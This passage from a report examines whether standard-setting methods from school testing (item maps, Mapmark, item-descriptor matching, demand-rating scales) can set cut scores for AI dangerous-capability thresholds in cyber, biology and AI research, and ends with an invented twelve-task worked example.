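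Trinity's preparation for its workshops gives more direct evidence of trouble at the boundaries between levels. Judges took quizzes in which they selected key words in CEFR descriptors, put descriptors in order or matched them to their official levels. They had to score at least 80% to continue. Most of the first-attempt scores Kanistra reports were high, and many were perfect. But on the scale for relaying specific information in writing, four of the 15 judges scored below 80%, with a low of 54%. On the scale for online conversation, one judge scored 23%.

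These judges were language specialists chosen partly for their knowledge of the CEFR. They mostly blamed the intermediate "plus" levels, and one wrote that they were comfortable with the six main levels but struggled with blends of two. A judge who can't reliably tell which level a descriptor belongs to will also be unsure of every match that uses that descriptor. Repeating the quiz until the score is high enough teaches judges the official answers but doesn't make the wording any less vague.

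Clear wording also helps only if judges rely on it. After the speaking workshop, Trinity asked the judges to rank what had influenced their ratings. Their own experience of taking the test came first, their experience with real students second and the group discussion third. The descriptors tied for fourth with other judges' ratings. In the writing workshop, the descriptors came second, just behind the candidates' texts. The case for matching depends on judges comparing the work with the descriptor, but the speaking judges reported giving more weight to other things.

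A wide threshold region may therefore mean the descriptors are vague, though indecision, tempting wrong answers and clues elsewhere in the test can also widen it. To isolate the effect of wording, organisers could give two similar panels the same booklet with different descriptors, then compare the widths of the regions and the cut scores. Without that comparison, they can still look at the items inside a region and ask which phrase in the descriptors the judges interpreted differently.

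## Can dangerous-capability tasks be placed on one item map?

An item map needs a difficulty for every task, measured on one consistent scale. Researchers can build such a scale for cybersecurity tasks from AI systems' results, but it is least precise for the hardest tasks, which matter most for safety. There is much less reason to think that biology tasks could go on the same map, because the studies that built these scales left biology out, and a system's hacking ability may not predict its knowledge of viruses well.

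### What a task suite contains

The tasks in a dangerous-capability suite vary far more than the items in a school test. A system can answer a virology question in seconds, but an agent (an AI model plus a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files) may spend an hour on a hacking exercise and longer on a research-engineering problem. A suite might also include written laboratory plans that a biologist has to grade.

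Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this variety in *BRIDGE* when they put five collections of tasks on one scale. Tasks in Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, have a clear pass or fail because the agent either recovers the hidden flag or doesn't. Machine-learning competitions have no such line, so the researchers turned each one into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entrant and winning a medal. NAEP's booklets similarly give a three-point question three pages. The model behind the *BRIDGE* scale assumes that task results are independent, but the three results from one competition are not, because an entry that wins a medal is also valid.

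Graded work is harder to convert into success or failure. For a collection of office tasks from 44 occupations, an AI judge scored each piece of work from 1 to 5, and a 4 counted as success. The judge had no expert answers to compare the work with, and Liu and colleagues call its scores at best a proxy for what experts would prefer.

Reducing grades to passes can also change which system looks best. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, each in two harnesses, on finding and repairing security flaws in 353 small programs. GLM-5.3 completed the most repairs in both harnesses, but Kimi K3 had the highest average score when partial repairs counted.

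### Eleven examinees instead of thousands

The German reading study drew on 13,897 students, and Trinity used the answers of 2,359 candidates to place its listening items on the map. But few AI systems are available to attempt a new suite of tasks, and each attempt costs money.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks, with four attempts at each. Every task is a real open-source program into which the researchers inserted security flaws. The agent has an hour to find and repair the flaws without knowing what kind or how many there are. A repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the program still works. These tasks measure defence, but organisers would face the same problems in placing a set of attack tasks on one scale.

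Under the one-parameter (Rasch) model, the standard error of a task's difficulty is roughly

SE = 1/√(Σ P(1 - P))

where the sum runs over all attempts and P is the chance of success on each. If every agent has an even chance on a task, 44 attempts give a standard error of 0.30 logits, while 1,000 students would give 0.06. If every agent has a 90% chance, the figure for 44 attempts rises to 0.50.

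Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if an agent's four attempts at a task were independent. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44. When an agent fails a task once, three more attempts often add little information about how hard the task is for other agents.

Researchers can get more examinees by putting the same models in different harnesses. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the harness. On two coding benchmarks, this method predicted the results of new combinations almost as well as a statistical model fitted to data that included those results. It also lets researchers pool results from leaderboards that have few agents in common. But nine models in two harnesses don't amount to eighteen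 independent examinees, because a weakness in one model is likely to show up in both harnesses.

Refusals can also make a task look harder than it is. CWE-bench, for example, counts an attempt as a failure if the model's safety filter blocks it. In a dangerous-capability suite, models would probably refuse the most alarming tasks most often. Organisers would have to leave refusals out of the calculation or test versions of the models that don't refuse.

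### A map made from agents' results

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to all their results, which placed agents and tasks on one scale. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. The top and bottom tiers are therefore about 1.5 logits apart.

Sixty-six tasks lie above the strongest agent, meaning that its predicted chance of success on each is below 50%. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, the 95% interval for this count was 48 to 78. The count also depends on the response probability criterion, which is 0.50 here. Raising it to 0.67 could put more tasks above the strongest agent.

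Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent, so the results cannot rank them by difficulty. Each could have any difficulty above some level, and a program can give it a location on the map only by adding an assumption. A judge who reached these tasks in an ordered item booklet would have no reason to think the one on page 240 was easier than the one on page 250. If no system has yet reached a capability threshold, the right cut score may well lie among tasks like these.

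One possible remedy is to predict a task's difficulty from its contents. Ge and colleagues trained a model on features of coding tasks, including the problem statement, the correct solution and the tests that check it. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure; guessing at random would score 0.50. On new tasks from a familiar benchmark, their best predictors scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for a model fitted to all the results. On a new benchmark, they scored 0.67 to 0.74. The researchers describe those predictions as a coarse first estimate, which might separate easy tasks from hard ones but would not settle the order of the top 20.

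### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The time people take to complete a task can also serve as a measure of its difficulty. It is available even for tasks that no AI system has solved, and it is easier to interpret than a logit.

Liu and colleagues compared item difficulty with human completion time on 170 software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. For each task, METR had estimated how long a person with relevant expertise, but no knowledge of the particular problem, would take. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to AI systems' results and found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, a relationship that explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute task would take a person about two and a half hours.

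They then used the line to predict human times for Cybench tasks. The line explained 45% of the variation in those times, and 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. This is encouraging for a map that covers both software and hacking. However, the researchers left out the tasks that no model had solved, so the comparison does not test the top of the map.

The two fields are also only weakly connected. Of the nine models with Cybench results, only one, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, had also attempted METR's tasks. The other links come from models that attempted a third collection of tasks, which were software repairs. Liu and colleagues deleted half of their results at random and found that the difficulties hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97. But random deletion leaves every field connected to the others, unlike a suite in which most agents never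 attempted the biology tasks.

Mixing kinds of tasks also makes the map more sensitive to the response probability criterion. METR's tasks discriminate sharply between stronger and weaker systems (a = 3.92), while the office tasks do so weakly (a = 1.10). In this model, raising the criterion from 0.50 to 0.67 moves a task up the map by 0.71/a. A typical METR task moves up 0.18 units, equivalent to 16% more human time, and a typical office task moves up 0.64 units, equivalent to 69% more. An office task just below a METR task can therefore end up above it.

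The time a person takes to complete a task is a better measure of difficulty for long, methodical work than for tasks that need specialised knowledge. A virologist might need two minutes for a question that a software engineer could not answer in a week, so the virologist's time is a poor guide to how hard the question is. Liu and colleagues leave knowledge-intensive tasks to future work.

Cybench uses a measure that is easier to collect, the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. It ranges from a few minutes to more than a day. It doesn't show how long a typical team would take, and a tedious task can take hours without being difficult.

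### Risk analysts already use an ordered list

Some estimates of the danger from AI already depend on ranking tasks by difficulty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with AI. To use the models, they had to convert an AI system's benchmark score into the hardest task the system could solve.

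Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks in its developer's evaluation. The analysts counted five untested tasks as failures, which gave a score of about 20 out of 42, or 48%. They then credited the model with solving the easiest 48% of the list, up to a task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes.

The analysts acknowledge that a model that solves a 40-minute task may fail a shorter one. The developer's breakdown shows this, with success rates of 99% on tasks under 21 minutes, 50% on tasks from 21 to 90 minutes and 14% on longer ones. This pattern suits an item map well, because in IRT the probability of success falls gradually as difficulty rises, but it rules out a sharp line between solvable and unsolvable tasks.

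The same analysts' difficulty ranking for BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, looks much worse. BountyBench has no human completion times, so they combined four rankings made by AI models and had an expert check part of the result. The best agent had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the analysts credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14, none of the next 14 and three of the hardest 19. Five successes are too few to show that the ranking is wrong, but they give no sign that it predicts what an agent can do.

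In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave cybersecurity experts an ordered list of five Cybench tasks, with first-solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers had told them that the chance without AI was 25%.

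The experts had some of the same trouble as Bookmark judges. Two of them gave a lower final estimate for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity. Some participants also felt pulled towards a higher number at each step because the tasks came in ascending order.

The largest disagreement was between the experts' two discussion groups. One thought that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would greatly help a criminal group with limited skills. The other thought that competition exercises are too tidy to resemble real malware development, and gave lower estimates. An item map can't settle this disagreement, because judges who agree completely on the order of the tasks can still disagree about which one marks a dangerous system.

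### Reading a capability level off a curve

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes a rule that needs tasks grouped at set difficulty levels but no exact position for each task. The evaluator runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each level as a curve. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

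Results from SecProbe show how much a model's measured capability level depends on that rate. Luo and colleagues designed 30 sets of matched tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every version five times. It passed 44% of attempts at the easy level, 27% at the medium and 13% at the hard. If the rate is set at 10%, the model's capability level is above hard. At 20% it is between medium and hard, and at 50% it is below easy.

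A 10% chance of success is a much lower response probability criterion than the 0.67 common in school testing. On a Rasch scale, a system has a 10% chance on tasks 2.2 logits above its ability and a 67% chance on tasks 0.7 logits below it. The two criteria therefore correspond to task difficulties 2.9 logits apart, nearly twice the distance between the top and bottom tiers of agents in CWE-bench.

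A low rate makes sense if an attacker can keep trying. With a 10% chance each time, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on CWE-bench rose from 64% with one attempt to only 73% with four. Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise success, which is easy with a working exploit and much harder with an untested laboratory protocol.

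The rule assumes that the designers' difficulty levels are correct, but designers can get them wrong. Only 22 of SecProbe's 30 sets followed the intended order from easy to hard. That is enough to draw a curve from averages. But an item map shows each task separately, and a judge would find many out of place.

### What Mapmark's domains would need

Mapmark also requires domain scores. CWE-bench has ten classes of security weakness that could serve as domains, with 17 to 40 tasks in each. If these tasks are a sample of those someone could have written, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points in the smallest class and 8 in the largest. A biology domain with five tasks would have a standard error of 22 points, so a judge would have little reason to care whether the score was 45% or 60%.

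Domains should also differ in difficulty, and the weakness classes don't differ much. The average agent passed 55% of attempts overall and 45% in the hardest class. On NAEP's mathematics chart, a borderline Proficient student's domain scores ran from 8% to 90%. Like NAEP's four broad content areas, the weakness classes are probably too similar in difficulty to make useful domains.

Grouping tasks by what makes them hard might work better. When Luo and colleagues increased the number and complexity of the flaws in a program, the pass rate fell by 13 points. When they made the program itself larger and more complicated, it fell by 8 points. A domain of single flaws and a domain of several connected flaws would probably differ more in difficulty than two classes of weakness would.

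The most demanding requirement is that one ability must predict performance in every domain, as each row of Mapmark's chart assumes. Luo and colleagues compared their standard model, which has one ability per agent and lets tasks differ in discrimination, with two alternatives:

| Model | What it adds or removes | Correlation of agents' ranks with the standard model | Shared choices among the next 20 tasks |
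|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | All tasks discriminate equally | 0.96 | 16 |
| Several strengths | Each agent can be better or worse in particular programming languages and security categories | 0.98 | 18 |

This supports ranking agents more strongly than it supports charting their domain scores, because two agents can have the same overall ability and very different profiles. If an agent has an even chance on a typical task, a strength of one logit in memory safety raises its chance there to 73%, and a weakness of one logit in access control lowers its chance there to 27%, but its overall rank need not change. Luo and colleagues report how well the ranks agree, not how large the separate strengths are.

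Agents' profiles seem to vary in CWE-bench, where no agent leads in every class. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three of the ten classes outright. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the classes are small and the four best agents are within three points of one another overall. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and the reverse was true of 17.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, and a single ability is harder to defend across fields. When Murray and colleagues asked experts whether a model's hacking skill would carry over to negotiating a ransom, some argued that abilities used to rise together because they came from the same general training. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning on technical tasks, so a model can become much better at code without becoming much better at writing, and the same could happen with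 code and virology.

On a joint map, a cut score would tie each level of hacking skill to a particular level of biology skill, and a system that had improved at only one of them would not match any row of the map. Separate maps avoid this problem. They also suit capability thresholds that concern one kind of harm, because being bad at hacking does not make a system that can help make a biological weapon any safer.

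### Judges who meet tasks outside their field

A joint map would also cause trouble for the judges. In one NAEP study, judges from particular occupations encountered items irrelevant to their occupation. A biologist on a panel for a mixed suite would have the same problem with cyber tasks.

Suppose a panelist is setting a cut score for systems that could help a novice produce a virus, and page 12 of the booklet asks the agent to break into a web server. She may not know how hard the task is, and even if someone explained it perfectly, success on it would have no bearing on the threshold she is judging. If she places her bookmark before page 12, she may set the cut score too low because of an irrelevant task. If she continues past it, her cut score implies that a system dangerous in biology must also be able to hack. She could defer to a cybersecurity specialist on the panel, but then the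 panel would have fewer independent opinions than judges.

Mapmark's columns would let a panelist setting a biology cut score find the biology tasks quickly, and she could ignore the cyber domains. But the scale would still depend on both fields. If most of the tasks were about hacking, agents' hacking results would largely determine their estimated ability, and she would be setting a biology cut score on a scale that mainly measured hacking.

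## Can dangerous-capability tasks be matched to written capability levels?

The thresholds that AI developers publish today are poorly suited to matching. Most concern how much a system would help an attacker or how much harm would follow, and a judge can't tell either from reading a single task. The judge can tell what the task demands, and researchers have built scales for rating those demands that both people and language models can apply. These scales are the closest existing method to item-descriptor matching. But a hard task isn't necessarily dangerous, so someone still has to connect the ratings to a threshold.

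### The thresholds as level descriptors

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies, describes capability thresholds as levels of capability "which would pose severe risk". These thresholds are therefore defined partly by risk, whereas a school-test descriptor covers only what students know and can do.

Item-descriptor matching needs each threshold to describe what the examinee can do and to have another described level below it. The table below checks eight thresholds for both. The thresholds come from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the general definitions in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "Uplift" means the help a system gives people beyond what they could manage without it.

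| Threshold | Key wording | What it describes | Level beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Effect on a person | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Ability | Known weapons |
| Anthropic, automated research | Can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress doubles in speed | Ability or outcome | None |
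| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm | A "tracked" level with less harm |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" that adds expected harm | Harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Ability | AI progress has already sped up |
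| OpenAI, High | "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Harm | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Harm | High |

Three of the eight come close to a level descriptor because they describe work the system can do. But they describe whole jobs, and a single task covers only part of a job.

Google DeepMind probably has better material for descriptors than the wording it has published. It sets its critical levels by tracing the main paths to severe harm and working out the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow them. A judge could compare a task with that set much more easily than with a phrase about expected harm.

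The levels beneath the thresholds don't help much either. Google DeepMind's tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks involves the same kind of attacker and the same reference scenarios as its critical level, except that the attacks could cause "significant but not severe harm". A judge can't tell which of the two levels a question about a failed laboratory procedure fits, because the knowledge needed to answer it is the same. Google DeepMind's tracked level beneath its research thresholds concerns stealth and awareness of surroundings, which are different abilities from research.

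Anthropic's two weapons thresholds look more promising because they mention people with different expertise: someone with an undergraduate science degree, and one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. However, the system helps the first person and replaces the second. A judge might decide that a question hard enough to stump most virologists can't belong to the known-weapons threshold, because that threshold mentions an undergraduate degree. But someone with that degree may need the system's help with exactly that kind of question. Some of Trinity's judges made a similar mistake about which level to record.

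Anthropic has one more threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies partly to systems that are "highly relied on" and have wide access to sensitive assets, but a task suite can't measure how much people rely on a system.

### Thresholds written in words of degree

Many of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly", "sufficient", "substantially" and "severe", and two careful readers can set very different thresholds for "significantly". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, that safety evaluations refer to levels of capability that nobody has defined or put on a scale.

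A written capability level can still be ambiguous when it includes numbers. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automated research. In its example of doubling, progress that normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year would multiply it by 81.

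Anthropic still had to revise this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. One unresolved question was whether a system would cross it if progress continued at a constant pace but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that such a system would not cross it, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A panel matching tasks to the threshold would have faced the same question, and the tasks would not have helped answer it.

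Revisions would also make more work for a panel. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and any judges who had matched tasks to the old wording would have had to review them again. School descriptors also change, but rarely as often as three times in four months.

Developers don't treat a fixed score as decisive. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. It now argues from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that, based on its evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High system needs adequate safeguards before release,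 and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

A cut score might fit better at a point below the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These can draw on test results and expert opinion. A panel could reasonably recommend a score for starting a closer investigation, even if it couldn't defend a score at which a system becomes dangerous.

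### From a task to a claim about people

Uplift is a comparison with a baseline. Google DeepMind compares people who have the system with people who have no generative AI. The baseline for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. But a task usually tests the system alone, without such a comparison.

Suppose a task is to explain why a cell culture keeps dying. The judge can write down the knowledge needed to answer it. To judge uplift, she would also have to estimate whether a novice would know to ask the question, could recognise a wrong answer, would have the skill to act on a right one, and could have found the answer in a textbook. She may have good opinions about all of this, but she would be estimating probabilities again, which the matching task was meant to avoid.

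Other tasks match only part of a threshold. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covers a whole project, from designing an agent through testing and formulation to spreading it, while a typical task covers a fraction of one stage. If a suite has equal numbers of tasks for four stages, a system scores 75% whether it passes every task in three stages and none in the fourth, or three quarters of the tasks in every stage. Which system is more dangerous depends on the attackers, because a team with its own specialist in the fourth stage may need no help there.

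Some tasks don't match any written capability level. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so most hacking exercises in a mixed suite would have no descriptor in its policy. General tasks such as installing software don't match a descriptor either, because they are useful for almost any project.

In a school test, a judge who can't choose between Basic and Proficient has probably found an item near the boundary. In a dangerous-capability suite, she may be undecided because the task covers only one stage of a project or has nothing to do with the descriptors. If the form offers only the levels, these answers will widen the threshold region without helping to locate the boundary. She would need separate answers for "part of this level" and "no level".

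### Rating what a task demands

A judge can describe a task's demands without deciding whether the task is dangerous, so a panel could keep its ratings when a developer rewrites a threshold. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that experts are bad at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system can do but good at explaining what their own work requires. They add that the requirements of work change more slowly than AI does.

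The most developed system of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", from Zhou and colleagues. A rater scores each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. A separate number shows how likely a guess is to fail.

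Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and the same item can be high on one scale and 0 on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Every level has a written description and three example items as anchors. The rater compares the new item with these and picks the level that fits. This is nearly the same judgement as in item-descriptor matching, except that the rater repeats it for 18 sets of descriptors and doesn't need an ordered booklet.

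The levels also have an intended spacing. An item is at level 3 if 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would contain at least one person who could answer it, which requires about 3 in every 1,000 people to be able to answer it. The figure is about 3 in 10,000 at level 4 and about 3 in 100,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues intended levels 1 to 5 of the knowledge scales to correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate study, so each of these scales sorts tasks from novice to specialist.

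These ratings can place tasks that no system has solved at different levels, which an item map built from agents' results can't do. ADeLe can also measure one system without results from any others. For each scale, it takes the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and finds the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model, that level was 4.3 in natural science.

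But the scale stops too early for some thresholds. By the spacing above, about 240,000 people worldwide could answer a level 5 item. Anthropic's specialists number in the hundreds, so the expertise they represent would be at about level 8. ADeLe would record this as 5+, along with a lot of easier material. Zhou and colleagues had very few good items at 5+ and suggest a second set of levels, from 5 to 10+, for items that reach the top of the current scale.

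A step of one level also doesn't mean the same thing on every scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compared ADeLe ratings with results from tests that people had taken. Each step up was supposed to divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The paper estimated that a step divides it by about 32 on the task-length scale and by about 5 on the knowledge scale, but barely reduces it on the comprehension scale.

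The exact figures are doubtful, because Romero and colleagues used language models to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to the whole world. They checked the method by having models estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On an international mathematics and science test, the models' estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the models made the estimates worse. Still, the differences between scales are large enough that "reaches level 4 on every scale" would be a poor definition of a dangerous system.

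### How well raters agree

Zhou and colleagues found that a person needs 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that speed, each judge would need 36 to 72 hours to rate a suite of 200 tasks on all 18 scales. Because human rating is so slow, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for most of the rating. They gave it one item and one scale's descriptions at a time, and it reasoned through them before giving a score. It produced 289,944 ratings in total.

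Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 ratings. Three people rated each item independently. If any two ratings were at least two levels apart, the raters discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority rating stood. GPT-4o's average agreement with this consensus was 0.86 on an index called r_WG, where 0.7 usually counts as good. Before discussion, the human raters' average agreement with one another was 0.83.

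The index compares the variance of the ratings an item received, s², with the variance expected from raters who choose levels at random, σ²:

r_WG = 1 - s²/σ²

With six levels, σ² is 35/12, or about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, and two ratings two levels apart have a variance of 2. An average agreement of 0.86 could therefore mean that GPT-4o was one level away from the panel on four items out of five and matched it on the fifth, or that it matched the panel on four and was two levels away on the fifth. Either result is good enough for describing thousands of items, but would be a concern for a cut score, which depends on telling neighbouring levels apart.

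The index can also be too high when raters use only part of the scale. Two raters who tossed a coin to choose between levels 1 and 2 would score 0.91, even though their ratings were unrelated. Zhou and colleagues partly guarded against this by including at least three items from every level.

Agreement varied by subject, from 0.94 for natural science, which includes biology, to 0.81 for formal science, which includes computer science, and a low of 0.75 for applied science, which includes medicine and engineering. The human raters blamed some of their own disagreements on tiredness and on items beyond their expertise. A panel of biologists and security specialists would have less trouble with unfamiliar items if each member rated only tasks in their own field.

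Prunty and colleagues used a stricter check and got a less reassuring result. They wrote 18 scales modelled on ADeLe and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,576 items. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.09 or less on both the scale for attention and inhibitory control and the scale for prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They had set a minimum of 0.30, so they dropped these two scales. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

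These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.86 for ADeLe, because the index, the scales and the raters were all different. No people rated the items, so the two models could have agreed on a wrong answer. But the study shows that a scale can have a clear name and careful descriptions and still produce almost no agreement between raters. An agent on a long hacking task needs to remember what it planned to do later, so losing the prospective memory scale would be a serious problem.

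Language models may also refuse to rate dangerous material. Zhou and colleagues lost 0.9% of their items because GPT-4o gave no usable rating; in some cases, OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the item. Those items came from ordinary academic benchmarks. Refusals would probably be more common in a suite about weapons and cyberattacks, as with the systems under test, and people would have to rate the blocked tasks.

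### What demand ratings leave out

ADeLe has no scale for danger. Its natural-science scale covers physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy, so a graduate-level question about the spectra of distant stars can get the same rating as one about how a virus enters a cell. Zhou and colleagues leave safety scales for other researchers to design. Judges on a dangerous-capability panel would need at least one more rating, of whether success on a task would contribute to the harm the threshold describes.

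The ratings also don't settle how abilities combine. A task may require several at once, and strength in one may or may not make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues handle this with an adjustable formula. For each ability k, they subtract the task's demand from the system's capability to get a margin, m_k. They then combine the K margins into a single value, z:

z = α - (1/τ) ln[(1/K) Σ exp(-τ m_k)]

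The chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(-z)). The constant α raises or lowers the chance on all tasks, and τ controls how far one ability can compensate for another. When τ is close to zero, z depends on the average margin, and as τ becomes very large, z depends only on the weakest ability.

The choice of τ can matter more than the ratings. Suppose α is zero and a system exceeds two of a task's demands by 2 but falls short of a third by 3. Its chance of success is 58% if abilities compensate fully, 13% if τ is 1, and 5% if the weakest ability decides the result. Prunty and colleagues set τ by checking how well their model recovers the known abilities of simulated systems. That is sensible for benchmark questions, but it provides no evidence about whether a system that is brilliant at planning but poor at troubleshooting could complete an attack.

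In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) proposes treating what judges write about a task as a claim to be tested. Her proposal is for educational tests, where experts or an AI system first assert each link between an item and a descriptor. The test's records show who made the assertion and whether examinees' answers have since confirmed it or cast doubt on it. An AI test suite could keep the same records. If systems that pass most level 4 tasks keep failing one that raters put at level 2, someone should look at that task again.

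AI systems' results can correct a task's difficulty rating in this way, but not a claim that the task is relevant to an uplift threshold. Testing that claim requires evidence of what people achieve with a system's help.

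## What do the two methods give on the same twelve tasks?

Neither method works well on an invented suite of twelve tasks from three fields when a panel treats the suite as one test. Mapmark gives a cut score that fails to flag a biology specialist, and item-descriptor matching may give no cut score at all. Both methods do better when the panel sets a separate cut score for each field, so pooling the fields does more harm here than choosing the wrong method.

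The example is invented because no published study appears to have used either method to set a cut score for an AI capability threshold.

### The closest published work

Researchers have applied the statistics behind item maps to AI safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted IRT models to six safety benchmarks, including bioweapon-uplift questions. Where items differed widely in discrimination, choosing each item to suit the model under test cut the number of items needed about 100-fold. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Both papers are about making measurement more efficient or clearer,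 not about finding the score that marks a model as dangerous. Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, covers validity, reliability and IRT but has no chapter on setting cut scores.

Researchers have also used methods from educational testing in work on AI, but for other purposes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes Angoff cut scores for tests of people who work with AI. In *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (2025), language models check whether school test items fit the skill statements attached to them. The researchers started from 3,011 pairs that experts had approved and made mismatched pairs by swapping in other statements. The models' task is close to item-descriptor matching, but the AI judges the test items instead of being tested on them.

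Guidance on capability thresholds allows such a method. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that a threshold can be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found or a description such as high-school level performance, and that evaluators should agree on it while designing the evaluation rather than debate it once results arrive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes translating evidence of capability into expected annual harm, which is a different approach from using expert panels.

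### The tasks

The table shows the invented suite as an item map, with cyber tasks C1 to C4, biology tasks B1 to B4 and AI research tasks R1 to R4. A judge has matched the tasks in bold to the descriptor for a dangerous level in their field, and the rest to the level below.

| Difficulty | Cyber | Biology | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | **R4** |
| 2 | | **B4** | R3 |
| 1 | **C4** | **B3** | R2 |
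| 0 | C3 | **B2** | R1 |
| -1 | C2 | B1 | |
| -2 | C1 | | |

The example uses the one-parameter model and a response probability criterion of 0.50, so each task's location equals its difficulty. It also treats the difficulties as known exactly, although real results from a handful of AI systems would give only estimates.

### Mapmark with one cut score

Treating each field as a domain gives these domain scores, the percentages of tasks that a system of a given ability should pass:

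| Ability | Cyber | Biology | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 23% |
| 1 | 77% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 89% | 77% | 60% |

Suppose the panel's first cut score is 1. The judges think that a borderline dangerous system should pass about 60% of the research tasks and about 40% of the biology tasks. At an ability of 2, the research score reaches 60%, but the biology score is 77%. At an ability of 0, the biology score falls to 40%, but the research score is 23%. Each biology task is one unit easier than the corresponding research task, so the biology score is higher in every row and no cut score gives the judges what they want. They settle on 1 as a compromise.

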